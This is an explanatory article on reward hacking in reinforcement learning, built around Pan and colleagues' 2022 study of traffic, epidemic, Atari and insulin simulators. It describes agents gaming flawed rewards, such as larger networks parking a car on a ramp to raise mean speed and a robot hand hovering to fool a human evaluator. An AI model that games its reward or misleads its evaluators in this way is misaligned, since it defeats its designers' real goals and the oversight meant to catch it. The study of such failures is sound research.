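# Proxy gaming in simulated control and medical tasks: when more capable agents score higher and do worse

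## Proxy rewards and Goodhart's law

Proxy gaming occurs when a learning system raises the score it is trained on in a way that harms the purpose behind that score. It arises in reinforcement learning, in which software learns how to act by trial and error, and researchers have recorded it in video games, text summarisation and automated driving. Much of the concern is that a more capable system may find a harmful way of raising a flawed score that a weaker system would miss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested this in simulators of road traffic, an epidemic, an Atari game and blood-glucose control.

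### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a piece of software called the *agent* acts on an *environment*. At each time step, the environment is in some *state*, such as the position and speed of every car in a road simulator. The agent observes all or part of the state and takes an *action*, such as accelerating by a certain amount. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. One run from start to finish is called a *rollout*.

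The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its *policy*. Nowadays this is usually a neural network, a large adjustable formula that turns an observation into an action or into probabilities over actions. Training aims to increase the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over the whole rollout, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Because the return covers the whole run, a policy can earn a high return by giving up some reward early, for instance by braking now to catch a gap in traffic later.

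Training typically starts with a policy that acts more or less at random. The training program runs the policy, records which actions led to higher returns than expected, and adjusts the network to make those actions more likely. It repeats this, often millions of times. The reward is this procedure's only information about what the designer wants, so if blocking a road earns more than clearing it, training pushes the policy towards blocking it.

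### Why the reward is usually a stand-in

Designers seldom manage to put the real goal into the reward. Most tasks worth automating have several conflicting goals, and Pan and colleagues note that designers instead reward something easier to measure or optimise.

Pan and colleagues give the well-being of a recommender system's users as an example of a goal that is hard to measure. Server logs don't record well-being, so engineers count clicks or minutes watched instead. According to an account they cite, this led YouTube to put too much weight on watch time and left users less satisfied.

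Other goals are easy to measure but still make poor rewards. A boat race is easy to time, but an agent that starts by steering at random will hardly ever finish, so nearly every rollout gets no reward and training has no better actions to reinforce. Designers address this by adding small rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. In *Specification gaming*, a review from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The agent got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly.

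Some designers instead train a second network to predict what human judges will approve of and use its predictions as the reward, but these predictions are also a proxy. In another case that Krakovna and colleagues collect, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it was grasping the object.

The *proxy reward* is the reward that the agent trains on. The *true reward* is the measure that the experimenters treat as the real goal; they use it to judge the agent but not to train it. The true reward is also a number that somebody chose, and it can be incomplete. Mean travel time, for example, omits much that a road engineer would care about. In a simulator, experimenters can compute both rewards for every rollout. Outside a simulator, designers often use a proxy because they cannot measure the true reward, so the two can diverge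 without anyone noticing.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is older than the machine-learning literature, and its usual name comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money as a way to control inflation, because it had kept a fairly steady statistical relation to incomes and so to prices. Each country tended to target the measure of money with the steadiest record. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the central banks had chosen.

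The British case shows how a measure can stop behaving as it did in past data. In 1971 the Bank of England ended its ceilings on bank lending, and the large banks ended their agreement on interest rates. The official index of money was M3, a broad measure that includes interest-bearing deposits. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper, Hacche (1974) fitted an equation to data from 1963 to 1971 and compared its forecasts with the ten quarters that followed. M3 outgrew the forecast in nine of the ten, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, a narrower measure consisting roughly of cash and current accounts, errors were that large in only two quarters. By December 1973, when the authorities in effect abandoned the new policy, broad money had grown by 72 per cent, according to Needham (2014).

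Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that banks competing for business raised the interest they paid on deposits while holding down the interest they charged on loans. At times the deposit rate was higher than the loan rate, so a firm could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Bankers called this the merry-go-round. It accounted for some of the growth in M3 but did next to nothing for the economy that M3 was supposed to track.

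Goodhart proposed his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In *Goodhart's law* he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. That modesty seems right, because the British episode is weak evidence for a law about targets. The Bank of England had changed the rules of banking at the same time, Hacche blamed the failed forecasts mainly on that change, and Britain announced no explicit monetary target until December 1976.

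Goodhart credits the popular version of his law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) is a study of auditing in British universities. Strathern drew on Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". *Building less-flawed metrics* gives priority for the underlying idea to the social scientist Donald Campbell, who studied how people exploit the metrics that others judge them by.

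Goodhart's wording concerns a relation between two quantities, which fails when someone uses one to control the other, while Strathern's concerns only the measure. The term is now used so widely that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, suspect it has become ambiguous. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define it precisely for reinforcement learning, in a sense close to Goodhart's. In their definition, optimising the proxy improves the true objective until the correlation between them breaks down, after which further optimisation makes the true objective worse.

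In the banking case, the relation broke because banks and company treasurers changed their behaviour when the rules changed. In reinforcement learning, it can break without anyone reacting. The training procedure itself searches for policies that raise the proxy reward, whether or not they preserve its correlation with the intended goal.

### What counts as proxy gaming

Strictly, *proxy gaming* means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. It has several other names, and authors differ on what each one covers.

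Pan and colleagues use the term *reward hacking* for agents that exploit gaps in a misspecified reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) apply it to cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Specification gaming* is broader. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their definition covers a student who copies another's homework, as well as a simulated walking robot that exploited a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. *Reward tampering* means corrupting the process that produces the reward, for instance a sensor or the computer memory that stores the signal. Skalse and colleagues regard it as a special case of reward hacking. It hardly arises in a sealed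 simulator, where the agent's actions cannot alter the reward function.

A true reward can be *poor* without having *fallen*, and these definitions leave room to confuse the two. Suppose that a designer wants shorter journeys and rewards an agent each time a car uses its indicator. The agent will learn to indicate often, but journeys will take about as long as before. Now suppose that the designer instead gives one point for every car that merges from a ramp onto the highway. Journey times will probably improve while the agent learns to merge. Once every car merges, the agent can earn no more points, and journey times settle at a mediocre level.

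Goodhart's law predicts that the true reward will rise and then fall while the proxy keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues call this "Goodharting" and class it as one instance of the wider problem of agents finding unintended ways to raise their reward. Neither outcome fits this pattern, because the indicator reward was never correlated with journey times, and the merging reward stops providing an incentive before it causes harm.

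A clip of a boat going round in circles is good evidence that the reward was faulty, but it doesn't show whether training had earlier made the boat better at racing. To see the true reward rise and then fall, an experimenter has to measure it at several levels of optimisation, either at several points in one agent's training or across several agents of different ability.

### Eleven cars and a ramp

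This example of the pattern uses invented numbers and simplifies a traffic situation that Pan and colleagues simulated. Ten cars on a highway and one car on a ramp each have 1,000 metres to travel. The agent drives the ramp car. The designer wants a short mean travel time and rewards mean speed, on the reasonable assumption that fast traffic means short journeys. The run ends after 300 seconds, and a car that has not arrived by then counts as having taken 300 seconds.

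| What the ramp car does | Speed of each highway car | Speed of ramp car | Mean speed (proxy) | Mean travel time (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges clumsily | 16 m/s | 10 m/s | 15.5 m/s | 65.9 s |
| Merges smoothly | 20 m/s | 15 m/s | 19.5 m/s | 51.5 s |
| Stops on the ramp | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | 22.7 m/s | 63.6 s |

While the agent is learning to merge well, the designer's reasoning holds: mean speed rises by 4 m/s and the average journey shortens by more than 14 seconds. Then the agent learns to stop. The highway cars no longer have to slow down for it, so each gains 5 m/s, for a total of 50, while the ramp car loses only 15. Mean speed therefore rises again, to 22.7 m/s. But the ten highway cars save only 10 seconds each, or 100 seconds in total, while the ramp car's time increases from 67 seconds to 300. The average journey is now 12 seconds longer than it was under smooth merging.

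Mean speed and travel time diverge when a car is stopped, because its speed cannot fall below zero but its travel time keeps growing. An agent rewarded for mean speed can therefore leave one car stopped and lose only a small, fixed amount of reward.

Mean travel time falls from 65.9 seconds at the start of training to 63.6 at the end, so a designer who compared only those two figures might well call the reward a success. That comparison would miss that the final policy is worse than one the agent had earlier in training.

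The harm is not guaranteed either. With 24 or more highway cars, the time saved on the highway would outweigh the ramp car's 233 extra seconds, so stopping would improve the mean travel time as well as the proxy. With ten highway cars and a run that ended after 150 seconds, the mean travel time for stopping would be 50 seconds, which would again look better than merging. Whether an experimenter records proxy gaming therefore depends partly on the number of cars and the length of the run, as well as on what the agent does.

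The arithmetic also doesn't show which agents will end up on the ramp. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would land closer to what the designer had in mind. That is plausible for intricate solutions, but braking to a halt is simple, and it isn't obvious in advance that an agent would need a larger network to find it.

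## The 2022 experiment: four simulators and nine flawed rewards

Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2020 that a better algorithm might find an exploit that a poorer one would miss, but this was still a conjecture. They concluded that designers would have to specify tasks more accurately as algorithms improved.

They had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the red brick over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the bricks.

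Such cases, like the clip of the circling boat, typically show one agent, with no weaker agent trained on the same reward for comparison. Flipping a brick is also easier than stacking it, so a poor learner might well learn to flip it and never learn to stack it. Testing the conjecture requires keeping the reward fixed and changing the agent, which Pan and colleagues did with nine flawed rewards.

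### Train on one reward, judge by another

Each of the nine tests paired a proxy reward with a true reward. Pan and colleagues trained a series of agents on the proxy, varying the size of the neural network, and then scored each agent on both rewards. If the conjecture is right, agents with larger networks should have higher proxy scores and lower true scores.

They ran these tests in four simulators that other researchers had built:

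- **Road traffic.** Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The agent sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars. It observes the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead and behind. One road layout has a ramp that joins a highway, and another has a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.
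- **A COVID-19 epidemic.** The simulated population and its infection rates use data from Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. It can then tighten, relax or keep the current social-distancing rules, which have five stages.
- **Riverraid.** In this Atari game a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. The agent sees the raw pixels of the screen and chooses among eighteen actions.
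- **Blood glucose.** The patient has type 1 diabetes, eats meals and wears a monitor that gives noisy readings. Every five minutes the agent looks at the last four hours of readings and insulin doses and decides how much insulin to give. The software extends a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

The training algorithm also differed between simulators. For traffic and the epidemic, Pan and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy away from the one that gathered the data. For glucose they used soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions and learns repeatedly from stored experience. For Riverraid they used IMPALA, in which many copies of the agent play in parallel and a central learner updates the policy from their combined experience. Because of these differences,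 agents can only be safely compared within a single simulator.

### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort their proxies by what is wrong with them, and they illustrate each kind with traffic.

A proxy with a *misweighting* error includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. For example, a city that wants short commutes and low carbon emissions might penalise both travel time and acceleration, but a proxy that penalises acceleration too lightly will allow too much pollution. A proxy with an *ontological* error uses a different quantity for the same idea, such as measuring congestion by average speed when the city cares about average commute time. A proxy with a *scope* error measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speeds only on its highways, an agent can push the congestion onto local streets.

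The table lists all nine proxies. The last two columns show whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell sharply at a threshold size where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call such a threshold a *phase transition*.

| Simulator | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of error | True reward fell? | At a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
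| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Rewards speed in place of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
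| Epidemic | Balance of economic, health and political costs | Penalises harm to health too lightly | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Balance of economic, health and political costs | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | High score with smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | High score | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
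| Glucose | Low expected cost of treatment | Rewards low health risk in place of low cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those five it fell at a threshold. A list of gaming incidents would have left out the other four proxies, since nothing went wrong with them.

Two rows need qualification. Pan and colleagues list low health risk as the objective of the glucose task in their summary, but they treat health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward when they discuss the result. The "No" for smooth movement in Riverraid applies only to larger networks. When the researchers trained an agent for longer on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward eventually fell.

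Misweighting did harm in one case out of four, and ontological errors did harm in three out of four. I don't think this is strong enough evidence for a designer to treat misweighting as the mildest kind of error.

The counts are very small, and the kinds are hard to separate. For example, ignoring political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the proxy that does this could just as well count as misweighting. The tallies would then be two out of five and two out of three.

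### Four measures of optimisation power

Pan and colleagues define *optimisation power* as the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. Nobody can measure that range directly, so the researchers varied four things that should widen it.

The main one was model size. They varied the width and depth of the actor network, which is the policy, and the critic network, which predicts the return and so helps training identify actions that did better than expected. The two networks were always the same size. Depending on the simulator, the largest agents had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. One policy for the ramp had only a single hidden layer of four units.

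Pan and colleagues regard model size as an imperfect stand-in for capability, because larger models do not always make more capable agents. A larger network can represent more policies, but training may not find a better one among them. They therefore added three checks:

- **Training steps.** They trained a Riverraid agent for longer, on the assumption that a sound algorithm gets better at its task with practice.
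- **Action resolution.** In the traffic simulator they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a number ε. With ε = 0.5, an intended acceleration of 0.7 becomes 0.5. A smaller ε gives the agent finer control.
- **Observation fidelity.** In the epidemic they raised the share of the population that receives random tests, which gives the agent a more accurate picture of the infection.

The true reward fell in all three of these checks, though only slightly in the epidemic simulator. Each check covers one proxy in one simulator, so this evidence is much more limited than the evidence on model size, which covers all nine proxies.

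The proxy reward results fit the conjecture less well. The proxy reward rose with longer training in Riverraid, but it stayed roughly level when the traffic agent got finer control and when the epidemic agent got better information. These two agents had not become more capable as measured by the reward they were trained on. Their results show that extra precision or information can come with a worse outcome, which is a weaker finding than the proxy reward rising as the true reward falls.

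Unlike the collected cases, the design still rules out the possibility that the agents caught gaming simply had worse rewards than the others. Within each series, the small and large networks were trained on the same proxy in the same simulator.

### Who chose the true reward

Pan and colleagues wrote both rewards in every pair and decided which one to call true. In the glucose task, they chose cost as the true reward, reasoning that a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest.

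*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) later reversed the roles, making the patient's health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy. An agent that spends more on insulin to keep a patient safer is gaming its reward by the 2022 labels, but improving the true reward by the later ones.

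Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, treat two of Pan and colleagues' rewards as the true one in turn, in each of three simulators. They also print the formulas, which show how much depends on the weights. For each day of the epidemic, the reward that includes political cost is:

R = −10C − 10P − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|Δs|

Here C is the fraction of the population in critical condition, s is the stage of the rules from 0 to 4, and Δs is the change in stage since the day before. P is the political cost, which applies only when the agent tightens the rules while less than 0.5 per cent of the population is infected, critical or dead. It rises to 1 as that share falls to zero. The proxy is the same formula without P.

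Tightening the rules once when nobody is ill therefore carries a 10-point penalty, the same as 100 days at the strictest stage or one day with the entire population in critical condition. A public-health official could reasonably reject those weights, and might then consider early restrictions good policy.

This objection does not undermine the comparison between agents. If training on one reward lowers another, and lowers it more in larger networks, that is a fact about optimisation whichever reward deserves to be called the goal. The objection weakens the totals more, because the experimenters constructed all nine cases. Five falls in nine is therefore not an estimate of how often flawed rewards go wrong in practice.

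An experimenter could also produce gaming artificially by choosing an absurd proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training an agent on the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but that this arguably isn't reward hacking because the negated reward was never a good proxy.

Pan and colleagues checked how closely each proxy reward agreed with the true reward. They took one policy from the first 1 per cent of training and another from the point where the proxy reward was highest, ran each 30 times, and computed the correlation between the two rewards across the runs. The correlation was positive in most cases, and it was lower but still high for the trained policies. The exception was the ramp task with mean speed as the proxy, the paper's leading example of reward hacking, where the correlation was negative.

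Mean speed was still a sensible choice. Laidlaw and colleagues found that under a policy imitating ordinary human driving, higher mean speeds correlated with shorter commutes. That correlation depends on how the cars behave, and a designer choosing a reward has usually seen only ordinary driving.

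## Traffic control: cars that block the ramp

In the traffic simulator, the larger agents learned to park on the ramp. Mean speed looks like a good proxy for short journey times partly because ordinary drivers don't do this.

### The roads and the drivers

Pan and colleagues ran their traffic tests in Flow, a toolkit for training agents to drive some of the cars in simulated traffic. Flow runs on top of SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), which tracks every vehicle individually.

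The Intelligent Driver Model controls the cars that the agent does not. It sets each car's acceleration from the car's speed, the gap to the car in front, and how fast that gap is closing. On an empty road, a car accelerates hard, then more gently as it nears its target speed. Behind another car, it tries to keep a gap that grows with its speed, and it brakes harder the faster the gap is closing. The model has no other inputs, so a car that comes up behind a stationary car stops and waits until that car moves.

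The agent observes only its own cars and their immediate neighbours, but its reward can depend on every car on the road. Its reward still rises when it stops a car on the ramp, even though it cannot observe most of the highway traffic speeding up, so training reinforces the stop.

The two road layouts match tasks in a set of benchmarks that Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues released in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (2018) so that researchers could compare their methods. Robohub's *Autonomous vehicles for social good* explains that in the merge network, the layout with the ramp, a car merging aggressively causes a shockwave that lowers the average speed of the whole system. According to *Traffic expertise meets residual RL* (2024), such disturbances can set off stop-and-go waves that spread back up the highway from the merge.

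The bottleneck network is a simplified model of the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland. Pan and colleagues placed one to four controlled cars in it among 10 to 20 simulated human drivers.

Holding cars back can be good engineering on roads like these. Vinitsky (2022), in *From sim-to-real*, reports that the flow out of the bottleneck begins to fall once about 1,500 vehicles an hour are entering it, and that autonomous cars could raise throughput by regulating the inflow. Traffic lights on real highway ramps also regulate inflow. An agent that makes a car wait is therefore not necessarily gaming its reward, because that depends on how long the car waits and who benefits.

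### Why stopping one car pays

In the best-documented case, mean speed replaces commute time as the reward. Pan and colleagues found that agents with small networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the cars already on the highway, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the mean speed because, as in the eleven-car example, the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

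A little algebra shows when this pays. Suppose that blocking the ramp lets each of N highway cars go faster by Δ, while each of k cars on the ramp loses its whole speed u. The total number of cars is the same either way, so the mean speed rises whenever

NΔ > ku

In that example, u was three times Δ, so stopping one car would have raised the score with as few as four cars on the highway. The condition is easy to meet on a busy highway with a short ramp.

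Laidlaw and colleagues write that commute times for the cars on the ramp become "arbitrarily long", but if new cars keep arriving on the highway, the total time saved there also grows without limit. If one car passes every two seconds and saves 10 seconds by not having to slow down, highway drivers save 5 seconds of travel time every second, while a single car stuck on the ramp loses 1. With these invented numbers, the net time saved would grow indefinitely while one driver stayed stuck.

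The queue reverses this. If another car reaches the ramp every 20 seconds and has to wait behind the first, about ten cars are waiting after 200 seconds. Together they have lost roughly 1,000 seconds, as much as the highway traffic has saved. After that, the losses exceed the savings, because the losses grow with the square of the time and the savings grow only in proportion to it. Whether blocking the ramp harms traffic as a whole therefore depends partly on how often cars arrive at the ramp.

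Laidlaw and colleagues trained their own agents on the simulated merge network and scored them on the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The agent trained on the proxy scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the −2,280 scored by a policy that imitated human driving. An agent trained on the true reward scored −930. Both agents' scores are medians over five training runs, so a single unlucky run does not explain the gap.

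### The terms of the reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, list the terms and weights of both rewards:

| Term | Weight in the proxy reward | Weight in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | not included |
| Commute time | not included | 1 |
| Acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Headway (the gap to the car in front) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

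These weights may not be the ones used in 2022. Pan and colleagues mention no headway term and print no weights, and Liu and colleagues took their set-up from Laidlaw and colleagues. Equal weights don't make two terms equally important, because a term's importance also depends on its units and on how much the quantity varies.

The two listed rewards differ only in that the proxy uses speed in place of commute time, so any disagreement between them comes from that substitution. The acceleration penalty, which is the same in both, probably favours blocking the ramp, because a parked car doesn't accelerate and the highway cars brake less when nobody merges in front of them. The true reward is therefore lower for blocking only if the added commute time outweighs the smoother ride.

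### Speed near the merge, and lane changes

Two other traffic proxies also lowered the true reward at a threshold. Pan and colleagues don't describe how the cars behaved under either, so readers have to infer the mechanisms from the rewards.

The first proxy measures speed only near the merge. This kind of error is easy to make in Flow, where one of the built-in speed rewards takes an optional list of road sections and ignores every car outside them. A car that waits outside the measured stretch doesn't lower the reward, so the right-hand side of the inequality above drops to zero, and holding that car back raises the reward as soon as any measured car goes faster as a result. The agent could also use a controlled car on the highway to hold up the traffic behind it, so that only a few cars at a time reach the measured stretch and cross it quickly. The agent therefore has a stronger incentive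 to game this proxy than to game mean speed over the whole road, even though both proxies measure the same quantity.

The second proxy penalises lane changes too lightly. Flow's version of this penalty subtracts a fixed amount whenever a controlled car changes lanes. A car that moves into a faster lane gains time, but the cars behind it may have to brake. If the penalty is too small to account for that braking, an agent that is good at finding gaps could raise its score by weaving through the bottleneck, while a clumsier one would gain little.

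This explanation is less certain than the one for the ramp, because Pan and colleagues state that the agent controls only acceleration. If so, it could affect lane changes only indirectly, through the speeds and gaps it creates.

Pan and colleagues mark the threshold sizes on graphs but don't state them in the text. A later part of their work gives a rough guide to these sizes. For each proxy, they chose a small or medium-sized policy that behaved acceptably. They labelled other policies as acceptable or problematic and left out ambiguous ones.

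| Proxy | Road | Hidden layers of the chosen acceptable policy | Policies labelled | Labelled problematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | Merge | One layer of 4 units | 23 | 7 |
| Speed near the merge | Merge | Two layers of 16 units | 16 | 9 |
| Misweighted | Merge | Two layers of 96 units | 10 | 7 |
| Misweighted | Bottleneck | Two layers of 64 units | 12 | 9 |

The chosen policies differ greatly in size. A network with two layers of 96 units has 9,216 connections between those layers, while one with two layers of 16 has 256. Larger policies may also have behaved acceptably, so these sizes can't be treated as the thresholds. But they are not evidence of a common size below which an agent is safe, and a designer could not assume that a network that behaved well under one reward would do so under another.

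Most of the policies in both misweighted rows are labeled problematic, yet Pan and colleagues report that only one of their two misweighted traffic proxies lowered the true reward as networks grew. This may be because one of the researchers labeled each policy by comparing its true reward with that of the others, so a policy could count as problematic even if true reward did not fall with network size.

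### Finer control of the accelerator

When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control by rounding its accelerations to multiples of a smaller ε, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about level. They motivate this test with a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second. The test differs from that example because a smaller ε lets the agent adjust its acceleration more finely but not more often.

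The result is also hard to explain by ramp-blocking. Stopping a car does not require fine control, because an agent limited to multiples of 0.5 can brake at −0.5 until the car stands still. If finer control had let the agent find a better exploit, the proxy reward should have risen.

A more likely explanation is that many policies earn about the same proxy reward but differ in their true reward. Halving ε keeps every available acceleration and adds new ones in between. This gives the agent more policies to choose from, and training on the proxy doesn't favor the ones with a high true reward. This would be a different failure from the one on the ramp, where the harmful policy scored *higher* on the proxy than the harmless one. Pan and colleagues don't report how the finely controlled cars drove, so we can't tell from their result whether this explanation is correct.

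### Whether a better measure would have helped

Rewarding short travel times directly, the obvious fix, is awkward in practice because a journey's duration is known only when it ends. It also depends partly on speed limits and existing congestion, which the agent cannot control. Researchers who train agents to run traffic lights therefore often reward some combination of other traffic measures.

Nor is it enough for a reward to have the right name. Flow includes a reward that its documentation describes as encouraging "minimization of total delay". For n cars with speeds v₁ to vₙ and a top speed limit V, it measures each car's delay as the fraction by which the car falls short of V. It then subtracts the total from n and divides by n:

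[n − Σ(1 − vᵢ/V)] / n = (mean speed) / V

The delays cancel, leaving mean speed divided by a constant. An agent trained on this reward would have the same incentive to block the ramp as one trained on mean speed, although a designer who read only the reward's description would expect the reward to discourage blocking.

Average travel time can fail in a similar way. Traffic studies often average only completed journeys, so blocking the ramp would remove the worst journeys and make the average look better. The commute time that Pan and colleagues used rose when the cars stopped, so it must have counted the cars still waiting.

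A reward based on speed can work, however, if it gives extra weight to very slow cars. Another of Flow's rewards scores how close the cars are to a target speed. It squares each car's shortfall, adds the squares and takes the square root, so one stationary car counts for much more than several slightly slow ones. With the speeds from the eleven-car example and a target of 25 m/s, smooth merging scores 0.77, stopping on the ramp 0.70 and clumsy merging 0.61, which matches their order by travel time. With 22 or more highway cars, though, this reward would favour stopping too.

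Flow's developers were evidently aware of the problem. They provide a penalty for very slow cars that, according to the documentation, helps discourage agents from "gamifying a network" through standstill behaviour. By default, it deducts one point for each car below 0.3 m/s. This would not have offset the gain in the eleven-car example, where stopping raised the mean speed by 3.2 m/s. An agent could also avoid the penalty by driving at 0.31 m/s, which would take a car 54 minutes per kilometre.

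Flawed rewards are common outside this simulator as well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues applied eight simple checks to reward functions from published research on self-driving cars and found "near-universal flaws". But finding a flaw in a reward function doesn't establish that an agent would learn to exploit it.

### From the simulator to a real road

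Real drivers stuck behind a parked car would honk, steer around it or call the police, and some would take another route the next day. The Intelligent Driver Model includes none of these reactions, so the exploit lasts longer in the simulator than it would on a road. On a real road, the reactions might disrupt traffic so much that blocking the ramp no longer raised the mean speed, or the blockage might cause accidents, which the simulated reward does not account for.

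The simulated gain from blocking the ramp may also be inaccurate. Blocking raises the reward because merging cars disturb the traffic, so the size of the gain depends on how realistically the simulator reproduces that disturbance. Vinitsky trained agents on a full-scale SUMO model of part of the I-210 highway in Los Angeles and found the resulting traffic waves "very unrealistic". Vinitsky later built a simpler simulator from data collected on the road where a field test was planned, and controllers trained in it drove safely in that test, which suggests that careful calibration can make simulated training useful. The ramp experiments, however, show how agents respond to a reward in one model of traffic, and the sizes of the effects are not forecasts for a real highway.

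A more basic objection is that this exploit is easy to catch, since anyone who watched a single run would notice a car standing on the ramp. Pan and colleagues argue that in applications such as traffic control, the true reward may be observed only occasionally or not at all. Their argument is not very convincing for a permanently blocked ramp, because the drivers stuck on it would soon complain.

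The argument is stronger for milder versions of the same behaviour. An agent rewarded for speed near the merge might hold each car on the ramp two minutes longer than necessary. No car would be stuck permanently, the measured traffic would flow well, and the waiting cars would look much like those at an ordinary ramp signal. Someone would have to time whole journeys to find the harm, including the wait on the ramp, which the reward leaves out.

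## Epidemic response and insulin dosing

In two of Pan and colleagues' other simulators, the harm is less obvious than that of a driver stuck on a ramp, because the larger agents did well by measures that most people care about. They kept intensive-care use low during an epidemic and lowered a diabetic patient's health risk. They lost true reward because the epidemic restrictions came before the public could see a reason for them, and because the safer treatment used more insulin. Whether either result is bad depends on whether early restrictions and extra insulin should count against the agents, as the experimenters chose to count them.

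### A simulated town

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) introduced the epidemic simulator PandemicSimulator in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* to find out whether a learning agent could time restrictions better than simple rules. The simulated town usually has 1,000 inhabitants, and the software follows each of them hour by hour through homes, schools, shops, hair salons and a hospital.

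The disease follows a modified SEIR model, a standard scheme whose letters stand for susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Exposed people carry the virus but cannot yet pass it on. Infected people may have no symptoms, feel ill or become critically ill, and some die. A susceptible person's risk on a given day depends on how many infectious people they meet. If each such contact passes on the virus with probability a, then n contacts infect the person with probability

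1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a = 0.02 and ten infectious contacts, the risk is about 18 per cent. Halving the contacts to five lowers it to about 10 per cent. (The simulator gives each infectious person a different value of a, so some spread the virus more than others.)

The agent plays the government and moves one step at a time between stage 0, with no restrictions, and stage 4, the strictest. The higher stages reduce contacts through measures such as limits on gatherings and closures of schools and businesses. Each inhabitant has some probability of ignoring the rules in any given hour.

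The agent relies on unreliable test results. Tests miss some cases and wrongly flag some healthy people, and most people without symptoms go untested. When Kompella and colleagues ran the simulator with no restrictions, everyone caught the virus and infections peaked around day 25. The official figures were too low throughout and lagged behind the true ones. In their original version of the simulator, the agent also sees how many people are in hospital, while Pan and colleagues mention only test results.

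Pan and colleagues used data from Austin, but the simulator is not a forecast for the city. Kompella and colleagues had tuned the original version to the timing of deaths in Sweden, which they chose because it had restricted daily life least. They say this shows that tuning is possible, and they warn that the simulator's many free parameters can change its behaviour dramatically. The direction of an effect, such as fewer critical cases after earlier restrictions, is therefore more believable than its size.

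### How much political cost weighs

The harmful epidemic proxy leaves out political cost. In the version of the task used in later experiments, Liu and colleagues list proxy weights of 10 for infection, 0.1 for the stage of restrictions and 0.01 for changes of stage. The true reward has the same three terms plus political cost, weighted at 10.

These weights are misleading without the scale of each quantity. The scales in the table come from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' formula, in which the infection term is the share of the population in critical condition. The table also assumes ten hospital beds per 1,000 people, as in the original simulator.

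| Term | Weight | Range of the quantity | Typical or largest daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people critically ill | 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 when the hospital is exactly full |
| Stage of restrictions | 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 at the strictest stage |
| Change of stage | 0.01 | 0 or 1 | 0.01 |
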